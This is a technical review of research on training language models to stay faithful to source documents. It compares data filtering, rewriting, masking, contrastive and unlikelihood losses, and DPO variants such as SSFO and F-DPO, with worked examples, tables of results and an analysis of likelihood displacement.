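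Unsupported claims can also have low loss. If a reference mentions that Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon and the passage doesn't, the loss may be low because the model has already learned that fact. An unsupported stock phrase may also have low loss if it appears in hundreds of training references. Flores and Cohan compared references with and without unsupported names, numbers and dates, and found no significant difference in loss before fine-tuning. After one pass through the data, the unsupported references had higher losses, but the two groups still overlapped too much for any cutoff to separate them. Most of a sentence consists of ordinary words, so one unsupported word has little effect on the sentence's overall loss. On the Cochrane data, unsupported names and dates had an average loss of 1.59 after one pass, compared with 0.33 for supported ones, so Flores and Cohan also tried truncating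 on the loss of those tokens alone.

### Dropping sentences or whole examples

A more direct filter compares the reference with its source. Flores and Cohan had a program find the names, numbers, dates and medical conditions in each reference and check that they occur in the source. They then deleted either the sentence with the unsupported item or the whole example, and fine-tuned BART, a summarisation model much smaller than today's chat models, on what was left. These are the percentages of outputs that contained at least one unsupported item:

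| Dataset | Ordinary training | Loss truncation | Truncation on names and dates | Drop sentences | Drop examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane (medical abstracts) | 69.3 | 42.7 | 20.6 | 42.1 | 37.1 |
| MedEasi (medical sentences) | 35.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.7 |
| ASSET (simplified sentences) | 17.0 | 14.2 | 6.9 | 12.8 | 22.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 68.1 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 32.0 | 66.7 |
| XSum (one-line BBC summaries) | 76.9 | 72.6 | 75.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 |

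No method is best on every dataset, and on XSum none helps much. Deleting whole examples left only 245 of the 3,568 Cochrane pairs, and on ASSET it made the model worse even though more than 90% of the data remained. On CNN/DailyMail, deleting sentences halved the rate, while deleting whole examples barely changed it. Flores and Cohan don't explain this difference.

The best Cochrane result came with a drop in ROUGE, which measures word overlap with the reference, from 44.7 to 21.8. Some loss of overlap is expected when the reference contains invented dates, but a drop of about half suggests that the summaries also lost content, and summaries that state less have fewer chances to fail this test. The cleaning and scoring programs also detect the same kinds of item, so a model could improve on names and dates and still get the relations between them wrong.

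### Rewriting the reference

Filtering works best when there is plenty of good data. Adams and colleagues, in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), worked with hospital records, where filtering would have removed most of the material. They used the summary of a patient's stay as the reference and all earlier notes as the source. Only 41% of the reference sentences passed their test for support, so they rewrote the other 59% instead of removing them.

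No corrected versions of the unsupported sentences existed, so the researchers created training data by corrupting supported ones. One model corrupted each sentence by swapping medical terms and filling in deleted words, and a second model was trained to restore the original using the notes. The second model then revised the unsupported references. Summarisers trained on the revised references were more faithful, informative and fluent than those trained on the original or filtered ones, according to both automatic measures and human readers.

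Their showcase example is less reassuring. The original sentence says a patient received two cough medicines that the notes don't mention. The revision drops the medicines and says she was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she arrived on the floor. But the notes appear to say that the emergency ward had taken her off BiPAP before the transfer. The revised claim therefore still seems to be wrong, even though every medical term in the revision is in the notes.

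*FaithDial* (2022) used people to do the rewriting. It starts from Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker is supposed to answer from a given passage. Only 20.9% of those answers were faithful, and many of the others contained opinions or invented personal experiences. Trained workers edited 84.7% of the answers. *FaithDial* then trained T5, a general text model, on each version of the data and tested both models on the same conversations. A classifier flagged as unfaithful 46.5% of the responses from the model trained on the original answers and 4.3% from the model trained on the edited ones. Training on the original answers with loss truncation reduced the 46.5% only to 41.4%.

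The fall from 46.5% to 4.3% probably overstates the gain. The classifier was trained on data from the same project, with edited answers among its faithful examples and unedited ones as its unfaithful examples, so it may be partly detecting the editors' style. A separate measure, which generates questions from a response and checks the answers against the passage, rose only from 75.2 to 79.5 out of 100. When T5 trained on the unfaithful answers first and the edited ones afterwards, the classifier flagged 2.0% and the question-based score was 80.1, so the unfaithful answers did no lasting harm on either measure.

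### Masking the unsupported words

Masking unsupported words out of the loss keeps the rest of the reference as it is. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained a detector on 2,000 XSum summaries in which people had marked the unsupported words. The detector classifies each grammatical link between two words as supported or unsupported by the article. If an article describes seven games and the arrest of some fans, a summary with "seven games arrested" has one supported link, between "seven" and "games", and one unsupported link, between "games" and "arrested". They then fine-tuned BART on 50,000 XSum examples, leaving every word that the detector flagged out of the loss.

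Seven people judged summaries of 50 articles from this model, one trained normally and one trained with loss truncation. The average share of "factual" votes was 37.4% for ordinary training, 39.1% for loss truncation and 46.5% for masking. The share of words the detector flagged as unsupported fell from 32.2% to 23.7%, but the human votes are better evidence because the detector had also chosen what to mask. Since the articles and the base model were the same, the comparison isolates the effect of removing bad targets. More than half of the votes on the masked model's summaries were still not "factual". On test summaries, the detector found 84% of the unsupported words, but 38% of the words it flagged were supported.

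*Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models* (2021) trains a model normally for 5,000 steps, then for another 5,000 ignores the individual tokens with the highest loss, which requires no detector. This made summaries more faithful without making them copy more from the source. The same method applied to the average loss over whole summaries did not reliably separate good summaries from bad ones.

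### Penalising wrong answers

Dropping, rewriting and masking all stop rewarding a bad claim, but they don't teach the model that the claim is bad. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood term, which penalizes unwanted text, to reduce repetition. *Don't Say That!* (2019) then applied it to dialogue replies that people had labelled as contradictory.

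Cao and Wang (2021) tested penalties on summaries in *CLIFF*. They left the references unchanged and added wrong summaries, which they made mostly by corrupting the references. One reference says a rare owl found emaciated in Flintshire is recovering. In the corrupted versions, the owl was found in Bettisfield, another place named in the article, or in a field in South Yorkshire, which the article doesn't mention. They also collected summaries that the model had written with low confidence in a name or number.

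They used these wrong summaries with two losses. The unlikelihood loss was applied to every token of a wrong summary, including the many correct ones. The *contrastive* loss works on the model's internal representations of whole summaries, pulling those of the reference and its paraphrase together and pushing those of the wrong summaries away. With BART on XSum, a question-based faithfulness score was 33.09 for ordinary training, 30.86 to 33.21 with unlikelihood, and 33.15 to 33.35 with the contrastive loss. Unlikelihood lowered the score with five of the seven kinds of wrong summary. Over both datasets, the contrastive loss beat unlikelihood in 12 of 14 comparisons that used the same wrong summaries.

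The differences in automatic scores are tiny, but human judges saw larger ones when they compared summaries of 100 XSum articles with those of the ordinarily trained model. With the contrastive loss and the model's own low-confidence summaries, they rated 31.3% more faithful and 7.0% less faithful. With unlikelihood and invented names, they rated 26.3% more faithful and 11.7% less. On CNN/DailyMail, the contrastive loss did just as well when the "wrong" summaries were summaries of other articles (20.7% more faithful, 2.3% less) as when they were the model's own low-confidence summaries (20.0% more, 2.3% less). At least on that dataset, the gain didn't depend on showing the model unsupported claims.

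*FaithDial* tests more cleanly whether a penalty helps when the training targets are already good. A classifier flagged 4.3% of responses as unfaithful when T5 was trained on the edited answers. Adding a contrastive loss, with unfaithful answers as negative examples, reduced this to 1.4%. However, the classifier had been trained on some of those same unfaithful answers, and the question-based score rose only from 79.5 to 80.9.

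Both studies show the effect of adding a penalty, and Goyal and Durrett show the effect of removing bad targets. None of them trains two models on the same marked errors, masking the errors for one and penalising them for the other. Cao and Wang include a model trained on filtered references, which scored lower than ordinary training, but they used a checkpoint that other researchers had released, so the filter was not the only difference. It is therefore still unclear whether penalising an error is better than ignoring it for summarisation models of this generation.

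### Labelling targets with control codes

Another option is to keep every reference and add a *control code* during training, a special token in the input that marks whether the reference is well supported. At test time, the input always contains the code for good support. This way, the model can learn fluent conversation from the poorly supported references without learning to imitate them by default.

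*FaithDial* tests a version with three codes: one for objective language, one for word overlap with the passage and one for whether the passage entails the answer. With the original Wizard of Wikipedia answers, the codes lowered the share of T5's responses that were flagged only from 46.5% to 45.2%, whereas using the edited answers without codes lowered it to 4.3%. Adding the codes to the edited answers raised the flagged share to 5.7% but improved the question-based score from 79.5 to 81.5. In both cases the responses shared more words with the passage, as expected with a code for word overlap. If the question-based measure gives higher scores to copied wording, some of its improvement may be due to copying.

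### Counterfactual contexts

Even with clean references, the model can answer from memory whenever the passage agrees with what it has already learned. Counterfactual passages prevent this. If the passage says that Apollo 11 landed in 1968 and the target answer is "1968", predicting the real year, 1969, increases the loss.

A recent method for such conflicts, ProbeRAG, trains the model to attend to the statements it disagrees with. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) describes the steps. GPT-4o splits the passages into single statements, and a similarity score selects those most relevant to the question. A *probe*, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input, flags statements that conflict with what the model knows, and special tokens mark them in the context. Fine-tuning then minimises

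(1 − λ) × cross-entropy + λ × attention loss,

where λ sets the balance. The attention loss is the average of 1 − a, where a is the attention that a later token pays to a flagged one. Each token's attention adds up to 1, so if a flagged statement has ten tokens, a later token can give them at most 10% each on average. The attention loss therefore can't come anywhere near zero, but it still pushes attention towards the flagged statements.

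On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, the share of responses from Llama 3.1 8B that exactly matched the planted answer rose from 49.0% to 91.7%. On questions with several false facts, it rose from 22.5% to 87.7%. The gain on FaithEval was much smaller, from 53.1% to 64.4%. On SQuAD, where the passages are true, exact matches rose from 46.0% to 53.3%, so the method did not make the model worse at answering from true passages.

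These figures compare the whole method with the untrained model given the full context, so they combine the effects of a shorter context, the conflict markers and the fine-tuning. Exact-match scores can also rise because a model learns to give short answers. This seems to have happened with Qwen3-8B, whose exact matches on FaithEval rose from 23.8% to 61.6%, while a score that gives credit for partial overlap rose only from 55.5 to 74.9. The smaller gain on FaithEval fits the earlier finding that counterfactual examples helped mainly with conflicts similar to those in training.

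### Examples where the right answer is to abstain

If every training question has an answer in its passage, the training data has no examples of what to do when the answer is missing. In many of the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations, people invented an answer when the passage didn't contain one. In one conversation, a speaker asks, "Do you surf?", and the other claims to love it, though the passage only defines surfing. The *FaithDial* editors had to acknowledge that they couldn't answer and then offer something relevant from the passage, so they changed the reply to say that a bot can't surf and to explain how surfers ride a wave.

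Questions that the passage cannot answer are common in conversation. A linguist read 45 of the edited dialogues and found such questions in 48% of them. Of the answers that admitted the information was missing, half responded to factual questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to requests for an opinion. *FaithDial* does not train a model without these answers, so its results don't show how much they contributed. These answers teach a model to say when information is missing, which is a different skill from the one cleaned summaries teach, but too many of them could teach it to decline questions that it could answer.

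### Recent experiments on current models

Newer supervised work uses larger models, but much of it addresses factuality. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B on answers restricted to what each model knew before fine-tuning. In one version, Evidence Rewrite, the model writes an answer and the procedure checks it against external evidence. In another, Recall Rewrite, a claim stays only if the model can recall it consistently. Both are modern forms of rewriting the reference. Methods of this kind reduced false statements on two factuality tests while largely preserving general abilities. Recall Rewrite worked best and also improved the models' refusals on questions they could not answer.

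That result suggests that a true, well-supported target can still be harmful if the model has no source for it. But the tests include no document, and the right filter depends on whether there is one. When the aim is faithfulness to a document, filtering by what the model can recall can keep unsupported claims and remove supported ones. For example, it would keep the remark about Aldrin, which the Apollo passage doesn't support, and remove a local councillor's age even if the article states it. The same caution applies to NOVA, which, according to *PRISM* (2026), filters instruction data by how familiar it is to the model.

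*Do I Really Know?* (2026) also applies masking to longer outputs. It trains a model to answer, question its answer and judge whether the two agree. It leaves false stages out of the loss but keeps them in the input, so that the model can learn to judge a bad answer without learning to write it. A stricter version masks everything up to the last false stage. This work again concerns factuality, but the distinction between learning to judge bad answers and learning to write them would matter just as much for a model that checks its summary against a document.

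*Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (2025) comes closer to faithfulness, although its mask hides words at random, regardless of support. The researchers masked input words during pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict words in a large body of text. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, and three language models judged their summaries on 100 samples from each of three datasets. The judges found fewer unsupported claims than without masking. However, they compared each summary with the reference summary, which is a poor standard of support on XSum because the filter that Flores and Cohan used flagged 46% of its training examples. A separate experiment applied the mask while fine-tuning Llama 3 8B. It hid random words of the response, left the source text intact and computed the loss only on the hidden words. This leaves the model fewer earlier words of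 the answer to rely on, which should help if, as Goyal, Baek and colleagues argue, those words often make the context unnecessary. The summarisation result doesn't test this idea, because the masking there came before fine-tuning.

Human annotations such as those in RAGTruth would make much better masks, because they mark the exact words that the context doesn't support. Keeping only the responses without a marked span would be a cruder approach. By Niu and colleagues' counts, it would leave 10,126 of 17,790 responses and reduce the share of business descriptions from 35% to 19%, because most of those descriptions contain an error. A model trained on the filtered set would therefore get the least practice at the task it most needs to practise. Masking would keep all the responses, which average 131 words and fewer than one marked span each. Niu and colleagues used the annotations to fine-tune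 Llama-2-13B to detect unsupported claims, then used this detector to reduce such claims in the responses of other models, including GPT-4. This is evidence that the annotations are useful, but it doesn't test their use in training a model to write responses.

### Learning from other people's sentences

Supervised training shows the model good answers but doesn't sample and correct the model's own mistakes, a limit that better references can't remove. During training, the model predicts the next token after a beginning taken from the training data, but in use it continues text it has written itself. Suppose it starts a sentence with "The trial included" when the abstract gives no number of patients. If no reference contains such a beginning, no term in the loss covers how to continue it.

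Corrupted answers fill this gap only if they resemble real mistakes. Goyal and Durrett found that detectors trained on artificial errors scored over 90% on similar errors in news summaries, but only 51% to 54% on real XSum errors, where guessing scores 50%. A summariser trained to avoid artificial errors may be equally unprepared for real ones. This is a reason to use the model's own summaries as wrong examples, as Cao and Wang did in one version. However, they selected summaries by low model confidence, which misses unsupported claims that the model makes with high confidence. BART gave a probability of only 10% to the first token of an unsupported "Manchester City", but 92% to the footballer Wayne Rooney's first name, which it supplied from memory. Cao and Wang also collected the examples before contrastive training, so the examples become outdated as the model changes.

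Welleck and colleagues addressed the same limit by having the model write continuations during training and penalising repeated phrases in them. A simple program can detect repetition, but detecting unsupported claims requires a verifier that can judge each new answer. *BALTO* (2026) combines the two ideas. It samples answers from the model during training, checks each claim against the document and looks for the smallest part that is wrong. If an answer says that Apollo 11 landed in July 1969 and the passage says 1968, only "1969" receives a penalty. The rest of the claim receives neither a reward nor a penalty, and the words of supported claims receive a reward. Training therefore targets the model's current mistakes, but it depends on the verifier at every step.

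## The preference loss and what it does to probabilities

Preference training doesn't need a verifier at every step, because it uses judgments only once, when someone builds the pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO is a widely used way to learn from such pairs, but Tulu-3 became much less faithful during its DPO stage to documents that contradicted what it had learned in training. Some of DPO's effect on a model comes from the choice of pairs, and the rest comes from the loss, which depends only on the gap between two probabilities and so lets both fall.

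### From a reward to a loss on pairs

DPO simplifies an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, developers train a reward model on people's preferences, then train the language model to write answers with high rewards. They also penalise the language model for moving away from a frozen copy of itself, the *reference model*, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it learned from. Let x be the prompt, including any context, and let π(y | x) and π_ref(y | x) be the probabilities that the model and the reference model give to an answer y. Training maximises the average, over the answers the model writes, of

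r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model. They start from a known result, which is that this objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, and Z(x) rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model, given the Apollo 11 passage with the wrong year, answers "1968" 20% of the time and "1969" 80% of the time, and the reward for "1968" is higher by 0.2. With β = 1, the best model answers "1968" 23% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty is weaker and the best model answers "1968" 65% of the time.

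Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. Rafailov and colleagues therefore rearrange the equation to express the reward in terms of the probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

They then use a standard assumption about preferences, the Bradley–Terry model. It puts the probability that people prefer one answer to another at σ(d), where d is the difference between the two rewards and σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. With y⁺ for the chosen answer and y⁻ for the rejected one, the difference becomes the margin

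m = β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)],

and the DPO loss is

L = −log σ(m).

Minimising the loss makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)].

Training moves the opposite way, so it pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−m) sets the size of the push. It is 0.5 at the start, when the model and the reference model are identical, and falls to 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. At a margin of −1, where the model has the pair the wrong way round, the factor is 0.73. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this factor training could ruin the model's output.

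In a test on Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons, compared with 57% for the older procedure. On news articles, which were not in the training data, the figures were 36% and 26%. GPT-4 judged how well and how concisely the summaries covered the important points, so these results provide little evidence about unsupported claims.

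### Both answers can become less likely

The loss contains the two probabilities only through their difference. With β = 0.1, quite different changes in the logarithms of the two probabilities give the same loss:

| Change for chosen answer | Change for rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +10 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| +3 | −7 | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| −2 | −12 | 1.0 | 0.313 |

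In the last row, the chosen answer's probability has fallen to about a seventh of its former value, and the rejected answer's to less than a hundred-thousandth. The loss is as low as it would be if the gap between these two changes had come entirely from the chosen answer becoming more likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. Their formal definition requires only that the chosen answers become less likely on average while the loss goes down, but usually the rejected answers become less likely too. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so the probability that the chosen and rejected answers lose must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those other answers are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

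Earlier researchers had blamed displacement on limited model capacity, many training examples or long answers. Razin and colleagues still found it when they trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3% at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts. This was harmless, because the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

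Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. A language model represents its current state as a long list of numbers, and it has a list of the same length for every word. The better a word's list matches the state, the higher the word's score. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen word's list minus the rejected word's list. Suppose the chosen word is "No", the rejected word is "Never", and each list has only one number, which measures how affirmative the word is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1 − (−2) = 1, so training makes the state more affirmative. One step of size 1 adds 1 to the score of "Yes", takes 1 from "No" and takes 2 from "Never". The score of "No" has risen relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score of "Yes" has risen relative to both.

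Training also adjusts the words' own lists, which pushes the probability of "No" up and that of "Never" down, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Razin and colleagues prove a general version for one-word answers. Apart from a term that is the same for every word other than the chosen and rejected ones, the log-probability of each such word changes in proportion to how well its list matches the difference between the chosen and rejected lists. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that the model's internal states can be adjusted freely.

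### Pairs that are too similar

For longer answers, the internal states along the way matter too. Razin and colleagues add up the model's states over all the tokens of each answer, giving S⁺ for the chosen answer and S⁻ for the rejected one, and define a similarity score, CHES, as

S⁺ · S⁻ − S⁺ · S⁺,

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. They predicted that chosen answers would lose more probability in pairs with higher scores. To test this, they took subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, at five levels of the score and trained on each subset separately. The order came out exactly as predicted, and at the low end the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other predicted nothing useful. A pair can therefore share most of its wording and still be safe, provided the model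 represents the two answers differently.

Razin and colleagues showed the practical danger when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two responses from the model for each request and marked a refusal as better than compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were already refusals, and a general reward model chose between them. After DPO on this data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 33.4% of the training requests, down from 74.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term for the chosen answer to the loss also prevented it, but filtering raised the refusal rate more.

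None of these experiments involves a document, but pairs for faithfulness training can have the same weakness. If a model writes two faithful summaries of an article and a judge prefers the shorter one, DPO will still raise the probability of the shorter summary relative to the other. Any probability the two summaries lose could go to another faithful summary or to an unfaithful one.

### SSFO: answers with and without the passage

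*SSFO* (self-supervised faithfulness optimisation; Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a method for making a model more faithful that relies on likelihood displacement instead of trying to prevent it. The model produces both answers in each pair, using 900 questions with passages from MS MARCO, a collection of search questions and web text. It writes the chosen answer when given the question and the passage, and the rejected answer when given only the question. No person or stronger model labels anything, which distinguishes SSFO from most other ways of building pairs.

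Both prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" if it was unsure, but Tang and colleagues discarded those replies, so the model can't learn when to abstain from the roughly 800 pairs that remained. Tang and colleagues then ran ordinary DPO with the passage in the prompt for both answers. This trains the model, when given a passage, to avoid the answer it would have given from memory.

In one example, the question is how to clean a computer screen. The chosen answer begins by referring to the passages, recommends a microfibre cloth and warns against paper towels and household rags. The rejected answer also recommends a microfibre cloth, or any soft dry one, and warns against liquids and chemicals. Tang and colleagues argue that such pairs have no difference in style for the model to learn, because it wrote both answers. That is largely true, but only the chosen answer mentions the passages,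 so DPO may also raise the probability of that opening. This could help, since a model that has written "based on the passages" will probably use them in the rest of its answer.

Tang and colleagues compared the trained models with the instruction-tuned models they started from. NQ-Swap has false names in its passages. MemoTrap asks for a familiar saying with an unusual last word, much like the quotation test that Goyal, Baek and colleagues used. In both, an answer counts as correct if any part of it matches the expected words. ELI5 asks for long explanations, and GPT-4 judged whether each one was faithful to the passages. Each cell gives the percentage before training, after SSFO and after SSFO-λ, a variant that pushes harder against the rejected answer:

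| Model | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 73.5 / 81.2 / 82.8 | 73.6 / 76.3 / 78.4 | 59.8 / 71.4 / 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 / 84.2 / 84.9 | 54.2 / 57.7 / 60.8 | 41.3 / 54.6 / 62.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.8 / 86.7 / 85.5 | 34.3 / 37.2 / 46.9 | 52.1 / 80.6 / 88.1 |

These are large gains for so little data, and 400 to 500 pairs were enough for about 85% of the average improvement. Some of the gain on NQ-Swap may come from copying, because its scoring rule favours longer answers that copy more of the passage. SSFO was also not always the best method. On MemoTrap, Qwen2.5 7B scored higher, at 63.1%, with a training-free technique that compares the model's word probabilities with and without the context as it writes.

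The benefit also shrinks as models grow, at least on MemoTrap. SSFO raised the score of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 25.4% to 41.1%, but that of the 72-billion-parameter version only from 67.0% to 67.4%. On NQ-Swap, the largest model still gained almost 6 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested SSFO, among other methods, in other languages and on general instructions, where its small training set may be an advantage.

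### Whether the probability moves to words from the passage

During SSFO training, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely, which Tang and colleagues argue was a good thing. They apply the result about one-word answers and sort the possible next words into three groups. A word from the passage should match the chosen answer's word and not the rejected answer's, and so gain probability. A word from memory should match the rejected answer's word and lose probability, while an unrelated word should match neither and gain little. If this is correct, the probability lost by the two answers goes mostly to words from the passage.

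The theorem supports this argument less than it seems to. It covers single-token answers, whereas SSFO's answers run to several sentences. After the first few words, the chosen and rejected answers have different beginnings, so there is no longer one position at which two words compete. The theorem also excludes the chosen and rejected words themselves. In a one-word answer, the word from the passage is usually the chosen word, and its probability can fall. Tang and colleagues also assume which words match which instead of measuring it. The theorem predicts a benign outcome under their assumptions, but it also explains why "Yes" gained probability when "No" was the chosen answer.

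Their evidence from MemoTrap is more useful. One prompt contains an instruction to end a quote with "right", followed by the start of the quote, "If you want a thing done right, do it". The requested word is "right" and the remembered word is "yourself". After SSFO, requested words became more likely and remembered words less likely, and the two changes had a correlation of −0.58. No other word's probability changed much.

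The probabilities changed in the direction a faithful model needs. The correlation adds less information because probabilities must sum to 1. When two words hold most of the probability, any method that lowers one tends to raise the other. The correlation would have been −1 if the other words' combined share had stayed constant, so that share must have changed on some prompts. Ordinary preference training in which the chosen answer became *more* likely could have produced the same figures. The test therefore shows that probability moved in the right direction on these prompts, but not whether displacement was responsible. Adding the SFT term from the refusal experiments would help settle this, because it would keep the chosen answer from becoming less likely. If faithfulness still improved as much, displacement would not be necessary for the gain.

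### When the chosen answer is imperfect

Tang and colleagues welcome a fall in the chosen answer's probability because a model that adds unsupported claims to its answers will also add them to the ones that SSFO treats as correct. They call these answers "silver" rather than "golden", and argue that training can still produce a better model than the one that wrote them.

This is plausible for one kind of error. Suppose the model, given the Apollo passage, writes that the landing was in 1968 and that Buzz Aldrin walked on the Moon. Without the passage, it writes the same but with the year 1969. DPO raises the probability of the unsupported remark about Aldrin in one answer and lowers it in the other, and these changes largely cancel if the surrounding text is similar. The changes for the two years don't cancel, so the model learns mainly from the difference that the passage made. Errors that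 come from memory in both answers therefore do little harm, but training doesn't reliably remove them.

If the model misreads the passage, however, DPO can reward the mistake. For example, the chosen answer might say that Michael Collins commanded the mission because his name is next to the commander's in the passage, while the rejected answer probably has the right name. The rejected answer can also be completely faithful, since the web passages are mostly true and the model often knows the same facts. In the screen-cleaning pair, both answers recommend a microfibre cloth, so both are acceptable, as in the pairs of two refusals. SSFO's results suggest that these problems were not severe in its data, but its overall scores cannot show how often they occurred.

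SSFO-λ leans further on displacement. Its loss multiplies the rejected answer's part of the margin by a number λ greater than 1:

L = −log σ(β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − λβ log [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

With β = 0.1 and λ = 1.5, the earlier falls of 2 and 12 give a margin of 0.1 × (−2 + 18) = 1.6 and a loss of 0.184 instead of 0.313. If both log-probabilities fall by 4, the ordinary margin stays at 0, but the new one is 0.1 × (−4 + 6) = 0.2, and the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.598. The model can therefore lower the loss by making both answers less likely, even if the chosen answer becomes no more likely relative to the rejected one.

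As Tang and colleagues raised λ from 1 to 1.5, scores rose on the four benchmarks they tried, for example from 76.2% to 78.3% on MemoTrap. They used 1.5 for Llama and Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen. The steady rise fits their account, but a larger λ also penalizes answers from memory more strongly, which might alone explain the rise. The extra freedom is safe only if the freed probability goes to faithful answers, and the loss does not ensure this.

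### F-DPO: correcting the order of the pairs

SSFO assumes that the answer written with the passage is the better one. General preference data instead records the choices of people or models, which may favor a confident mistake. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia might answer "Canberra" or write a fluent sentence naming Sydney. If the annotator picks Sydney, DPO trains the model toward the wrong answer.

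Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, propose a repair called F-DPO. It labels every answer as factual or not and makes two changes. If the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is factual, it swaps them. If the two answers then differ in factuality, it also subtracts a fixed amount from the margin:

L = −log σ(m − βλ).

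This λ is unrelated to the λ in SSFO. Pairs in which both answers are factual, or both false, keep the ordinary DPO loss.

Chaduvula and colleagues set λ to 100 for their main results. If β is 0.1, the model has to reach a margin of 10 before the loss on a pair with the subtraction is as low as an ordinary pair's at the start. The factor in the gradient starts at almost exactly 1, compared with 0.5 for ordinary DPO. At a margin of 1 it is still almost 1, while ordinary DPO would have reduced it to 0.27. The subtraction therefore gives these pairs about twice the initial weight and keeps that weight high long after ordinary DPO would have reduced it. It does not prevent likelihood displacement, because the loss still depends only on the gap.

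They applied the method to 45,000 pairs, some with false answers that a language model had made by corrupting correct ones. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels and also scored the trained models' answers. These are the percentages of answers with noticeable factual errors, for four of the seven models:

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
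| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO increased the error rate in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven, although Gemma 2 2B was still worse than before training. For Qwen2.5 14B, swapping alone reduced the rate from 8.0% to 3.6%, the changed margin alone reduced it to 3.2%, and both together reduced it to 0.8%. For Gemma 2 9B, swapping alone did as well as both.

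The same model labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from learning to match its judgments. The labelling prompt also included an instruction to mark vague or incomplete answers as errors. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, has fixed answers and so needs no judge. Qwen2.5 14B's score on it rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. The improvement is therefore probably real, but smaller than the error rates suggest.

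Similar pairs did clear harm in the refusal data, but they evidently don't always do so. When Chaduvula and colleagues removed the 10,000 pairs in which both answers were false, the error rate fell in two of five models and rose in three. This may be because two false answers to an ordinary question can differ a good deal in other ways.

F-DPO targets factuality, and its pairs are not chosen to include a document to check answers against. On the altered Apollo passage, the swap would rank "1969" above "1968", the reverse of what a faithful model should learn. The two changes to the loss would work just as well with labels for whether the context supports an answer, but a verifier would have to supply those labels.

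### Whether the preference depends on the context

Even correctly ordered pairs don't guarantee that a model learns to use the passage. When "1968" is preferred over "1969", the model can lower the DPO loss by learning to give the passage's date, or by learning that "1969" is a bad answer to this question whatever the passage says. Both widen the margin, but the second amounts to unlearning a fact and won't help with other passages.

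Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, measured this dependence in models that take images as well as text. These models often mention objects that aren't in the picture. The aim is faithfulness to the image rather than factuality in general. Each training example has an image, a question, a caption that correctly describes part of the image, and two answers, of which the rejected one mentions something that isn't there. Ko and colleagues compute the DPO margin twice, once with the caption and once without it, and call the difference the *contextual preference gain*:

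gain = m(with caption) − m(without caption).

They trained a small model, Qwen2-VL 2B, with DPO and with two of its variants, SimPO and RDPO, and measured the gain on 2,000 of the training examples. For all three losses, most of the gains were close to zero. Among several models, those with higher gains also mentioned fewer absent objects.

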